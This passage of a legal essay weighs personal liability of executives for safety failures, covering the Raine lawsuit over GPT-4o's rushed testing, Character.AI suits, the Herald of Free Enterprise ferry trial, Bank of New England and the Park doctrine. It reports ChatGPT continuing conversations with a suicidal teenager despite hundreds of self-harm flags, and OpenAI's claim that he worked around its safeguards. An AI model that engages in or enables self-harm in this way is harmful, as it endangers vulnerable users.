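| Length of the tests | One week | One week instead of months | One week, which was sufficient |
| Requests for more time | Employees complained | Safety staff asked and Altman refused | Leaders and the preparedness team agreed on a fallback plan |
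| Result | Many employees were dismayed, though they had expected a pass | An unsafe model reached the public | No corners cut, but more time next time |

The alleged overruling matters most to the case against Altman, but the Post's report does not support it. The Raines' lawyers follow the allegation with the quotation about the after-party, but the employee quoted said "they" and did not mention Altman. The lawyers also cite William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. According to the Post, Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he could testify about earlier practices but probably not about the GPT-4o tests. The family may well have other sources, since plaintiffs need not reveal their evidence in a complaint.

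Plaintiffs in later cases make similar claims. The amended complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025) blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" by OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, development, safety policies and deployment, which is close to the Raines' wording. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in their complaints. More complaints put more pressure on OpenAI to settle, but repeating an allegation adds no evidence for it.

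The Raines also sued ten unnamed "John Doe" employees and ten unnamed investors, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) has the same list. The Raines describe the employees as executives, officers, managers and engineers who took part in bypassing the testing protocols, overrode advice to delay, or gave suicide prevention a lower priority. The investors allegedly pushed for an early launch knowing it would shorten testing. The family says it does not yet know their names, but California lets plaintiffs sue unidentified people and add the names later, generally without losing the original filing date. The family can therefore wait until OpenAI's documents show who did what. The description of the employees is broad enough to include an engineer who ran the shortened tests on instructions.

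### Liability for taking part

A company officer is liable for the company's civil wrongs if they personally took part in them, including by ordering or authorising them, but not merely because of their title. The Raines therefore have to prove more than that Altman was in charge, though he cannot avoid liability just by showing that he was acting for OpenAI. This is why the Raines' lawyers keep writing that Altman "personally participated" in bringing GPT-4o to market. In some US criminal cases about food and drugs, by contrast, an officer's position can be enough.

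In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a leading California case, a resident put up outdoor lights after a burglary, and the board of her housing association ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder attacked her soon after the lights went off. The state's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors individually. It held that directors can be liable if they specifically authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct. They can also be liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, of a hazard under their control and negligently failed to deal with it. In either case, the plaintiff must show that a prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

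If courts apply the same legal test to a chief executive, the Raines may not need to prove that Altman ordered anyone to cut a safety test. They could argue that he controlled the launch date, should have realised that the model was unsafe and did nothing. But the last requirement protects an executive whom nobody told about the danger, because it judges prudence by what that person actually knew, so it is more forgiving than a full reasonable-steps standard.

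The strict liability claims look easier to prove, but they may not survive. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law covers products, while OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He expects plaintiffs to have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is harder to prove while there is no agreement on what reasonable AI testing looks like. Plaintiffs suing Altman would have to prove that he himself was negligent.

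The Raines also want punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence for these, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. The family relies on "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, which is close to recklessness. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent shared that state of mind or approved the conduct. Proof of what Altman knew would therefore help the family even if OpenAI paid all the damages.

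### Connecting the launch date to the harm

Even if the Raines prove that Altman moved the launch date and refused to give his staff more time, they would still have to show that this was a substantial factor in a death eleven months later. Their biggest difficulty is that the hurried tests in the Post's report were about catastrophic risks. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could help build a biological weapon might have revealed nothing about how it talked to a suicidal teenager.

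The family's best reply relies on safety scores that OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single questions. If they are right, testing longer conversations would probably have exposed the weakness before launch. But to blame the launch date, they need evidence that somebody planned or proposed such tests in spring 2024 and dropped them for lack of time. If nobody thought of them, the failure was in the test design, and a later launch would not necessarily have fixed it.

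The Raines also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or encouraged self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with instructions to let distressed users "feel heard and understood", to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". The family alleges that the rush produced contradictory instructions. In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care, although the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

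That second change came nine months after the launch, so the May deadline cannot explain it. It was a separate decision, possibly made by different people. The Raines attribute it to OpenAI and connect Altman to it mainly through their general allegation that he directed safety policy.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. This may be the family's best evidence on causation, because the warnings were about Adam himself. But it points to whoever decided what a flag should trigger, and the Raines do not identify that person.

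The family also needs to establish what OpenAI knew and when. On the day they sued, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. The family treats this as a confession, but concedes that OpenAI may have learned it only after the launch. Knowledge acquired in late 2024 would help prove that the company failed to warn users, but not that Altman knowingly released an unsafe model in May.

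### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promised to make the company's case respectfully and said that its answer to the family included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

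Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that Altman joined OpenAI in a general denial. It lists lack of causation, misuse and Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, among the defences. In a general denial, a defendant rejects every allegation at once without offering another version of events, so Altman did not have to explain who chose 13 May or what he told the safety team. None of the defences in these reports depends on the testing having been adequate, and if OpenAI wins on causation, a court may never have to decide whether it was.

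In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other lawsuits, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in the Superior Court of California. OpenAI and Altman supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating trial judge took over. During the pause, the parties had to keep discussing unresolved requests for evidence but could not ask a judge to enforce them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in four of the cases base their negligence claims partly on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Because that crime requires deliberate conduct, those plaintiffs could have to meet a more demanding fault standard than in an ordinary negligence claim.

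Murphy's order is the latest clearly documented step in *Raine*. Public accounts do not establish where the case stood at the end of 2026, and they report no verdict, no settlement and no ruling on Altman's personal liability. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a related suit that also names Altman, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The dispute was over whether relatives could pursue cases in state and federal court at the same time.

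### The claims against Character.AI's founders

An earlier case came closer to testing when the people behind a chatbot are personally liable. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and Character.AI's co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, let the case continue and kept both founders in it. According to Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, Conway held that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement in the product. The organisation called this especially notable for future cases against founders. Jurisdiction is only a court's power to hear a claim against someone, so the ruling did not find either founder at fault. It has little bearing on *Raine*,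 since Altman lives in California, but it could matter in Florida's case against him.

Conway's ruling on Google may be more useful to the Raines. According to the same lawyers, she accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and actually knew of the harms. The Raines' claim against the unnamed investors is similar, and they would need comparable evidence that an investor knew about the testing and did more than hope for an early launch.

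Lawyers disagree about whether *Garcia* also held that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so there was no finding on what either founder knew or did.

### Evidence inside a lab

To prove that a launch date caused a skipped test, a lawyer would ideally show that the plan once included the test, that someone then set or moved the date, that the lab dropped the test as a result, and that the person who insisted on the date knew it had been dropped.

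Successive versions of the test plan are the best place to start, because shared documents and code repositories usually record who changed what, and when. If a plan from March 2024 listed long conversations about self-harm and the April version left them out, the Raines would have the link they now lack. OpenAI's contracts with the evaluators it paid in several cities could support it, since they should show how many days of work the company first ordered. However, a version history seldom shows why something changed, and staff also delete tests because they duplicate others or do not work.

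Messages are more likely to give the reason. The allegation that Altman overruled his staff probably depends on messages in which somebody asked for more time and he, or someone speaking for him, replied. Messages could also show whether OpenAI chose 13 May before or after he heard about Google's event. If it was before, the alleged motive is wrong. The party invitation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can plan a party and still postpone a launch. If Altman refused by telephone, there may be no message recording it.

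Review records show what information the approvers received. For GPT-4o, these would include the scorecard sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the warning that the group would have limited time. An executive who saw that warning had reason to know that the review was limited. An executive who received no warning and a scorecard that showed no problems has a much better defence, and the inquiry then turns to who wrote the scorecard and what they left out.

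The Raines need sworn testimony to fill the gaps. A newspaper quotation from an anonymous employee is hearsay, so they would normally need that person, or someone else who was there, to answer questions under oath. Murati could say whether Altman took part in the April discussions and whether anyone asked for a delay. OpenAI's unnamed representative would be a useful witness for both sides, because they said that the tests were sufficient and that the schedule was squeezed. Naming Altman as a defendant should also make him easier to question, because California courts often require lawyers to question lower-ranking employees before they can question a top executive who is not personally involved.

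Testimony from another lawsuit helps only if it covers the same events. Elon Musk's case against Altman reached trial in spring 2026 with two claims left, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so the jury did not need to decide whether anyone had skipped a release review.

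## The Herald of Free Enterprise trial and the limits of adding up faults

None of the lawsuits over OpenAI's testing has yet required a judge to decide how culpable one person is for a shared failure. An English criminal court faced that question in 1990, when a ferry company and seven people stood trial for manslaughter. The company's ship, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, had flooded and capsized on 6 March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* puts the death toll at 193. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the company, but nobody was convicted.

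### How the ship sailed with its doors open

Cars and lorries drove onto the *Herald* through doors in the bow. The vehicle deck behind them was one long open space, so any water that got in could spread quickly and tip the ship over. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found that closing the doors was the job of the assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, a junior member of the deck crew. Stanley had gone to his cabin after his cleaning duties and slept through the call to stations. The bosun was the last man on the vehicle deck, but he left the doors open because closing them had never been part of his duties.

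The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was responsible for checking the doors. A 1984 company instruction required the officer loading the main vehicle deck to make sure they were secure when the ship left port. Officers had come to interpret this as making sure someone was at the controls, partly because another order required them on the bridge at about the same time. Sabel thought he saw Stanley heading for the doors, and left. Sheen considered Sabel's fault the most immediate of all.

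The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no light to show whether they were shut. Standing orders told him to assume the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a problem, so hearing nothing could mean that the doors were closed or that nobody had looked. The safety head in the invented example also assumed that all was ready unless someone reported a problem.

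A captain of a sister ship had asked for indicator lights in 1985. That ship had also sailed with its doors open, in 1983, after its assistant bosun fell asleep. Managers who read the request joked about it. One asked whether captains needed a light to tell them if "the deck storekeeper is awake and sober", and another wrote "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" The company fitted lights within days of the disaster. Sheen also found that company ships had sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times before, and that managers who knew of some of these incidents had not told the other captains.

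Sheen held everyone in management responsible, up to the board. His best-known finding was that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness" (quoted in *Legislating the Criminal Code*, a 1996 report by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales).

### What had to be obvious, and to whom

An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals: Stanley, Sabel and Lewry, along with the senior master who coordinated the ship's captains and three managers who worked ashore. In October 1990 the judge, Mr Justice Turner, directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, which left only Stanley and Sabel, the lowest-ranking, with a case to answer. Prosecutors then dropped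 the charges against them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

Under the test of recklessness that courts then used, prosecutors had to prove only that a defendant gave no thought to an obvious and serious risk, not that anyone knew of the danger. The case failed because they could not show that the risk was obvious.

Turner defined the risk as the ship sailing with its doors open while low in the bow, and capsizing. The bow was low because crews at Zeebrugge pumped water into the forward tanks so that the upper deck could meet the loading ramp. The risk had to be one that would actually have struck a prudent person doing the defendant's job. Prosecutors argued that the jury could infer this from the accident itself, because a defective system had let the ship sail with its doors open. Turner rejected the argument, holding that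 such reasoning might be enough for a civil negligence claim but that manslaughter needed evidence of a more serious failure of perception.

The prosecution's evidence was weak. Captains who had worked for the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. The Law Commission pointed out that this testimony did not necessarily defeat the prosecution's case and might even have helped it, since it suggested that nobody in the company had thought about the risk. But witnesses from other shipping lines described their own precautions and did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous. Prosecutors could show that other companies were more careful, but that was not enough to prove their case.

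The five earlier sailings did not settle the point, even against a manager who knew of them, because those ships had come back safely and the risk that Turner described included a capsize. Managers had also kept the incidents from the captains, which made it easier for the captains to say truthfully that they had never thought of the danger. Prosecutors could easily face the same difficulty in a young industry such as AI. A tester from a rival lab may be happy to say that their lab always runs a certain test, but much less willing to swear that leaving it out was obviously dangerous.

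In 1994 the House of Lords replaced the recklessness test with gross negligence, but the Law Commission thought Turner would probably have reached the same result under the new test. Adams (2021), in *Aspects of Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, lists the six elements prosecutors must now prove, including a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach. In *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells* (2016), the prosecution of an anaesthetist and a hospital trust, the court repeated that a prudent person must have foreseen a risk "not merely of injury or even serious injury but of death".

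A later appeal, *R v Rose* (2017), involved something closer to a safety shortcut. An optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes during a routine test, which would have revealed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because jurors had to judge the risk by what she knew at the time, not by what she would have learned from a proper examination. Someone who skips a safety test can make the same argument, since the missing result might have made the danger obvious, but the argument is much weaker if they already had a warning.

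### Why the faults could not be combined

The company went free because the individual defendants did. Under the identification doctrine, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. This favoured large organisations. The Law Commission found that prosecutors had charged companies with manslaughter only four times in English history. The only conviction had been in 1994, of a one-man company whose managing director was also guilty.

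One way round this was aggregation, which means adding together what several people knew or did to make up one offence. A dozen minor lapses at P&O might then have amounted to one gross failure by the company. Turner rejected this approach, and so did the Court of Appeal in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), which arose from a rail crash at Southall in west London. An express had passed two warning signals and a red one, with both of its automatic safety systems switched off and one man in the cab. Seven passengers died. The train company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine for what the trial judge called "a serious fault of senior management". But he would not let the manslaughter charges proceed without an identified guilty individual. The appeal judges agreed and left any change to Parliament.

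On individual defendants, the Court of Appeal quoted a sentence from an earlier dispute over the *Herald* inquest: "A case against a personal defendant cannot be fortified by evidence against another defendant." Under this rule, prosecutors could not use Sabel's mistakes to make up for a weak case against Lewry. Without it, someone who made only a small mistake could go to prison for the combined mistakes of others. The rule still allows one person's testimony to be used against another. If Sabel had told Lewry that nobody was at the doors, Sabel's account would have been excellent evidence of what Lewry knew.

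A supervisor can still be personally at fault for failing to notice that several people's work does not fit together, and those people's lapses can help to prove it. Prosecutors would have found this argument hard to use at P&O because, as the Law Commission noted from the Zeebrugge inquiry, no single individual was responsible for safety. The company's failure to give anyone that responsibility was among its worst faults, and it also made blaming any particular person harder.

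### Adding up what a bank's employees knew

American courts have been more willing to combine what employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a First Circuit appeal about unreported cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single payment. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until investigators subpoenaed it.

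The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had put that knowledge together.

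The judge did not let the jury add up employees' intentions the way it could add up their knowledge. To convict the bank, jurors also had to find that it had acted wilfully, either because one employee wilfully failed to file a report or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. They could judge that indifference from how the bank trained and checked its staff.

It is also doubtful that the prosecutors needed aggregation. A former teller testified that one head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". If jurors believed this, one employee had both the knowledge and the intent needed to make the bank guilty. But the jury acquitted Murphy and another head teller, Carol Orlandella, of helping the bank to break the law. Jurors do not give reasons, but they may have doubted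 the testimony, in which case the staff's combined knowledge mattered a good deal, or they may have thought that the bank deserved the blame.

| | *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1990 | *Bank of New England*, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault standard | Recklessness about an obvious and serious risk | Wilful failure to report |
| Could the court add up what employees knew or did to convict the company? | No | Yes for knowledge; wilfulness needed separate proof |
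| Could it do so to convict an individual? | No | No |
| Result for the company | Acquitted | Convicted on 31 counts |
| Result for the staff on trial | All seven acquitted | Both head tellers acquitted |

The reasoning in the bank case depends on the fact that a company can know things only through its employees, so US law treats what they learn at work as the company's own knowledge. An employee can know things herself, and her colleagues do not learn things on her behalf. In the invented lab, a US court could treat the company as knowing both that two tests were missing and that a third had produced a warning, but it could not treat the chief executive as knowing either fact merely because other staff did.

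Prosecutors can hold one person responsible for what others did, for example through conspiracy or aiding and abetting, but both require proof that the person knowingly joined in. In the bank case, the judge directed an acquittal on the conspiracy charge.

### What Britain changed in 2007

The *Herald* families' association campaigned for safer ferries and for making corporations more readily accountable for deaths (Spooner, 1995). The Law Commission proposed a new offence of corporate killing, partly because the public thought it wrong for junior employees to take all the blame while their employers escaped. Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008.

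Under the Act, an organisation commits an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach, but the jury doesn't have to find any individual manager guilty of an offence. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. Had the Act applied to the Herald trial, the jury could have considered the jokes about the warning lights. An article reproduced in LawTeacher's *Weaknesses in Current Corporate Manslaughter Regime* calls the new approach a "qualified aggregation principle".

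The Act does this only for organisations. The main penalty is a fine, and under section 18 an individual cannot be guilty of aiding or abetting corporate manslaughter. In 2000 the government consulted on penalties for individuals who contributed to a management failure, but it left them out of its 2005 draft bill, arguing that the ordinary law already covered people who were grossly negligent themselves. That was true, but that law had also led to the acquittals of Lewry and the managers above him. If the *Herald* sank today, a jury could consider the managers' failings together when deciding whether the company was guilty. It would still have to judge each manager separately, by whether that manager's own breach created an obvious risk of death.

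Prosecutors can also use section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes a director or manager guilty of the company's safety offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Neglect is much easier to prove than gross negligence, and the offence does not require a death. Prosecutors must still prove what each accused director or manager agreed to or neglected.

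## Food and drug executives convicted because of their position

In American food and drug cases, a court can convict an executive whose position gave them the power to prevent certain violations, even if the executive never knew of them. This rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine. The Supreme Court developed it in two cases, in 1943 and 1975, and in a 2016 appeal a court considered whether someone convicted under it could be sent to prison.

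### The drug wholesaler

Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a misdemeanour for "any person" to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

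An appeals court threw out the conviction, reasoning that only the drug dealer could be guilty and that the dealer was the company. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that a corporation can act only through individuals, and that if only companies were liable, an unscrupulous one could treat its fines as a licence fee. He held that the offence covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the forbidden shipment, whether or not they knew of anything wrong. He admitted that this could be hard on some people, but said Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who at least had the opportunity to find out, rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

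Frankfurter refused to say which employees have a responsible share. He thought any definition would be "too treacherous" and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, one of the four dissenters, objected that guilt is personal and that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He argued that Congress had to say so plainly if it wanted to convict officers who took no part in a violation, and the Act did not mention corporate officers.

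### The president of Acme Markets

The doctrine is harder to defend when the company is too big for its president to inspect. John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse. They found droppings along the walls and gaps under the doors large enough for rodents, and saw that rodents had chewed a hole in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. Inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

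Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts, four from the first Baltimore inspection and one from the second. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and was the only defence witness. He said he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would put things right. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he conceded that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company" and that, apart from the division head, the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities.

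The judge told the jurors that Park's title did not by itself require a guilty verdict, but that they could convict him even if he had not taken part personally or consciously done wrong. They had to decide whether his job gave him "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation" that led to the charges. They convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

An appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury could convict Park without finding any wrongful action by him. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion set out the rule that courts still use. Prosecutors have a case for the jury once they show that the defendant's position came with the responsibility and authority to stop the violation from happening or to put it right quickly, and that the defendant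 did neither. That failure sufficiently links the officer to the violation, so prosecutors need no further proof of causation.

An officer can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, since the Act does not require the "objectively impossible". The officer must first produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. Section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act instead puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

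Park never asked the judge to instruct the jury on powerlessness, but the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that the company's size would not have been enough to prove it. Even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent or quickly correct basic sanitary failures in 16 warehouses.

The prosecution used the 1970 letter to rebut Park's claim that he had reasonably relied on his staff. The letter showed that this system had already failed in Philadelphia, and the prosecutor told the jury that Park had kept it through two more failures in Baltimore. The law did not require proof that Park knew of any danger, but the jurors heard that he had received a warning. The Court accepted that juries "may demand more than corporate bylaws to find culpability". The same rule would apply to a president who had received no earlier warning, but jurors would probably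 be more sympathetic.

Justice Potter Stewart's dissent exposed uncertainty about the standard the majority had set. He read Burger's opinion as requiring negligence and agreed with that standard, but he objected that the judge had never explained it to the jury. In his view, the judge had in effect told the jurors to convict Park if they found him guilty.

### Three months in prison for the DeCosters

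Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, increasingly often. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, in 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought from it. That sample was negative, and no federal rule yet required egg tests after a positive result in a barn. The government estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. FDA inspectors then found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

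Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud and selling adulterated eggs. Each DeCoster pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, as a responsible corporate officer. In their plea agreements, they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had enough authority to detect, prevent and correct the sales if they had known. The government conceded that it had found nobody at the company who knew.

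Judge Mark Bennett sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He also found no evidence that they knew the eggs were infected. But he did not consider this a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive", because he found that they had ignored the positive barn tests by not testing eggs, and that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

The DeCosters appealed their prison sentences, arguing that the court was punishing them for other people's acts (vicarious liability). Several American courts have held that imprisoning someone on that basis violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

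Judge Diana Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, held that an officer in this position is accountable for their own failure to prevent or remedy the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. She concluded that both had been negligent because they knew or should have known that the eggs needed more testing. She also held that the offence requires no guilty mind, which leaves it unclear whether prosecutors must prove negligence in every case.

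Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the dissenter that prison for vicarious liability would raise serious constitutional concerns, but he avoided the problem by reading *Park* to require negligence. Because his vote was needed to uphold the sentences, the decision is much stronger authority for imprisoning a negligent officer than a blameless one. A lawyer who had co-written a brief supporting the DeCosters told Bloomberg BNA that food executives would welcome Gruender's view.

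Judge Beam dissented and would have allowed no prison sentence without a guilty mind. He pointed out that Park had paid $250 and Dotterweich had received fines and 60 days' probation. When the FDA alerted Quality Egg in August 2010, the company recalled hundreds of millions of eggs at great expense. He thought this was "hardly the stuff of 'guilty minds'" and doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent. Courts had imprisoned officers for this misdemeanour before, but he thought a 1943 case was out of date, and the defendant in a 2011 case had personally helped decide to run unauthorised clinical trials.

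On these facts, Murphy and Gruender have the better argument. The DeCosters had years of positive tests, and they had already cleared salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, so they knew which precautions worked. But Bennett found them negligent only on the civil standard of proof, because they had agreed to that standard in their plea agreements. An officer who insisted on a trial could argue that a jury must find negligence beyond reasonable doubt before any prison sentence.

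The full Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the DeCosters' case, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in May 2017, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*, so the disagreement over negligence remains unresolved.

### Asking who could have stopped it

The doctrine avoids much of the many-hands problem because prosecutors do not have to reconstruct what each person knew and contributed. They prove the violation and then identify the people whose jobs gave them the responsibility and power to prevent or correct it. Several people can be guilty at once because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Park*, this duty is not necessarily confined to one employee. Prosecutors also do not need to add together different people's faults, which the English courts refused to allow after the *Herald* disaster, because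 each officer is guilty of failing to use their own authority.

Suppose a statute made it an offence to release a model without eight specified tests. Under the doctrine, the invented lab's chief executive would probably be liable despite not knowing that two tests were missing, because the chief executive could have held the release until someone confirmed that all eight had run. The product head would probably be liable too, having had the power to restore the six-week review. So would the safety head, if the lab could not release a model without the safety head's signature. The engineer who logged the warning had no authority over the release and would have a strong defence. The evaluation lead's case is harder, because she chose which tests to drop but had no power to extend the deadline. She could plead powerlessness, but if her job included certifying the review as complete, prosecutors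 would reply that she could have refused to do so.

Ignorance protects senior executives much less under *Park* than under a knowledge standard. The hypothetical chief executive has the best defence of anyone under a knowledge standard, because nobody passed on the bad news. Under *Park*, the missing report may itself be evidence that the chief executive failed to set up a working system.

### Whether prison is fair without a guilty mind

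Critics object that a criminal conviction expresses blame, which someone who did not know of a violation may have done nothing to deserve. The Federalist Society (2012) complained that the doctrine convicts officers for wrongdoing "on their watch" without any personal fault. In a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, a coalition made the narrower argument that due process forbids imprisonment for a strict liability offence, while acknowledging that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for such misdemeanours.

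Beam supported this objection with *Staples v. United States* (1994). Staples owned an unregistered rifle that, without his knowledge, someone had altered so that it could fire automatically. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had not been required to prove that he knew about the alteration. Beam saw no reason to give the DeCosters less protection. Murphy replied that under *Staples* judges may consider what kind of product a law regulates, and that food and drug law protects people who cannot inspect what they buy. She also quoted an older ruling that requiring proof of guilty knowledge would make enforcement "difficult if not impossible".

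The main reply to the critics is that executives choose these jobs. Burger admitted that the duty was demanding, "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who voluntarily run businesses that affect its health. This is a good argument for requiring executives to look for problems and fining those who do not, but a weaker one for prison, because a person who accepts a duty of care has not agreed to go to jail for a violation that careful supervision would have missed. Gruender's negligence requirement removes most of that unfairness, although prosecutors must then prove negligence as well.

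In 1948 the Senate passed an amendment that would have limited criminal liability under the Act to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it. The Act does limit the punishment for a first misdemeanour to a year in prison, and a felony conviction requires either an earlier conviction or an intent to defraud or mislead. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) explains that this can include an intent to mislead the FDA.

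### The missing offence in AI law

The doctrine determines who is guilty of an offence, but a statute must first create that offence. Acme broke the law by keeping food in conditions where it might have become contaminated, so prosecutors did not need to show that any customer had fallen ill. Acme pleaded guilty, and the only real dispute was whether Park shared the responsibility.

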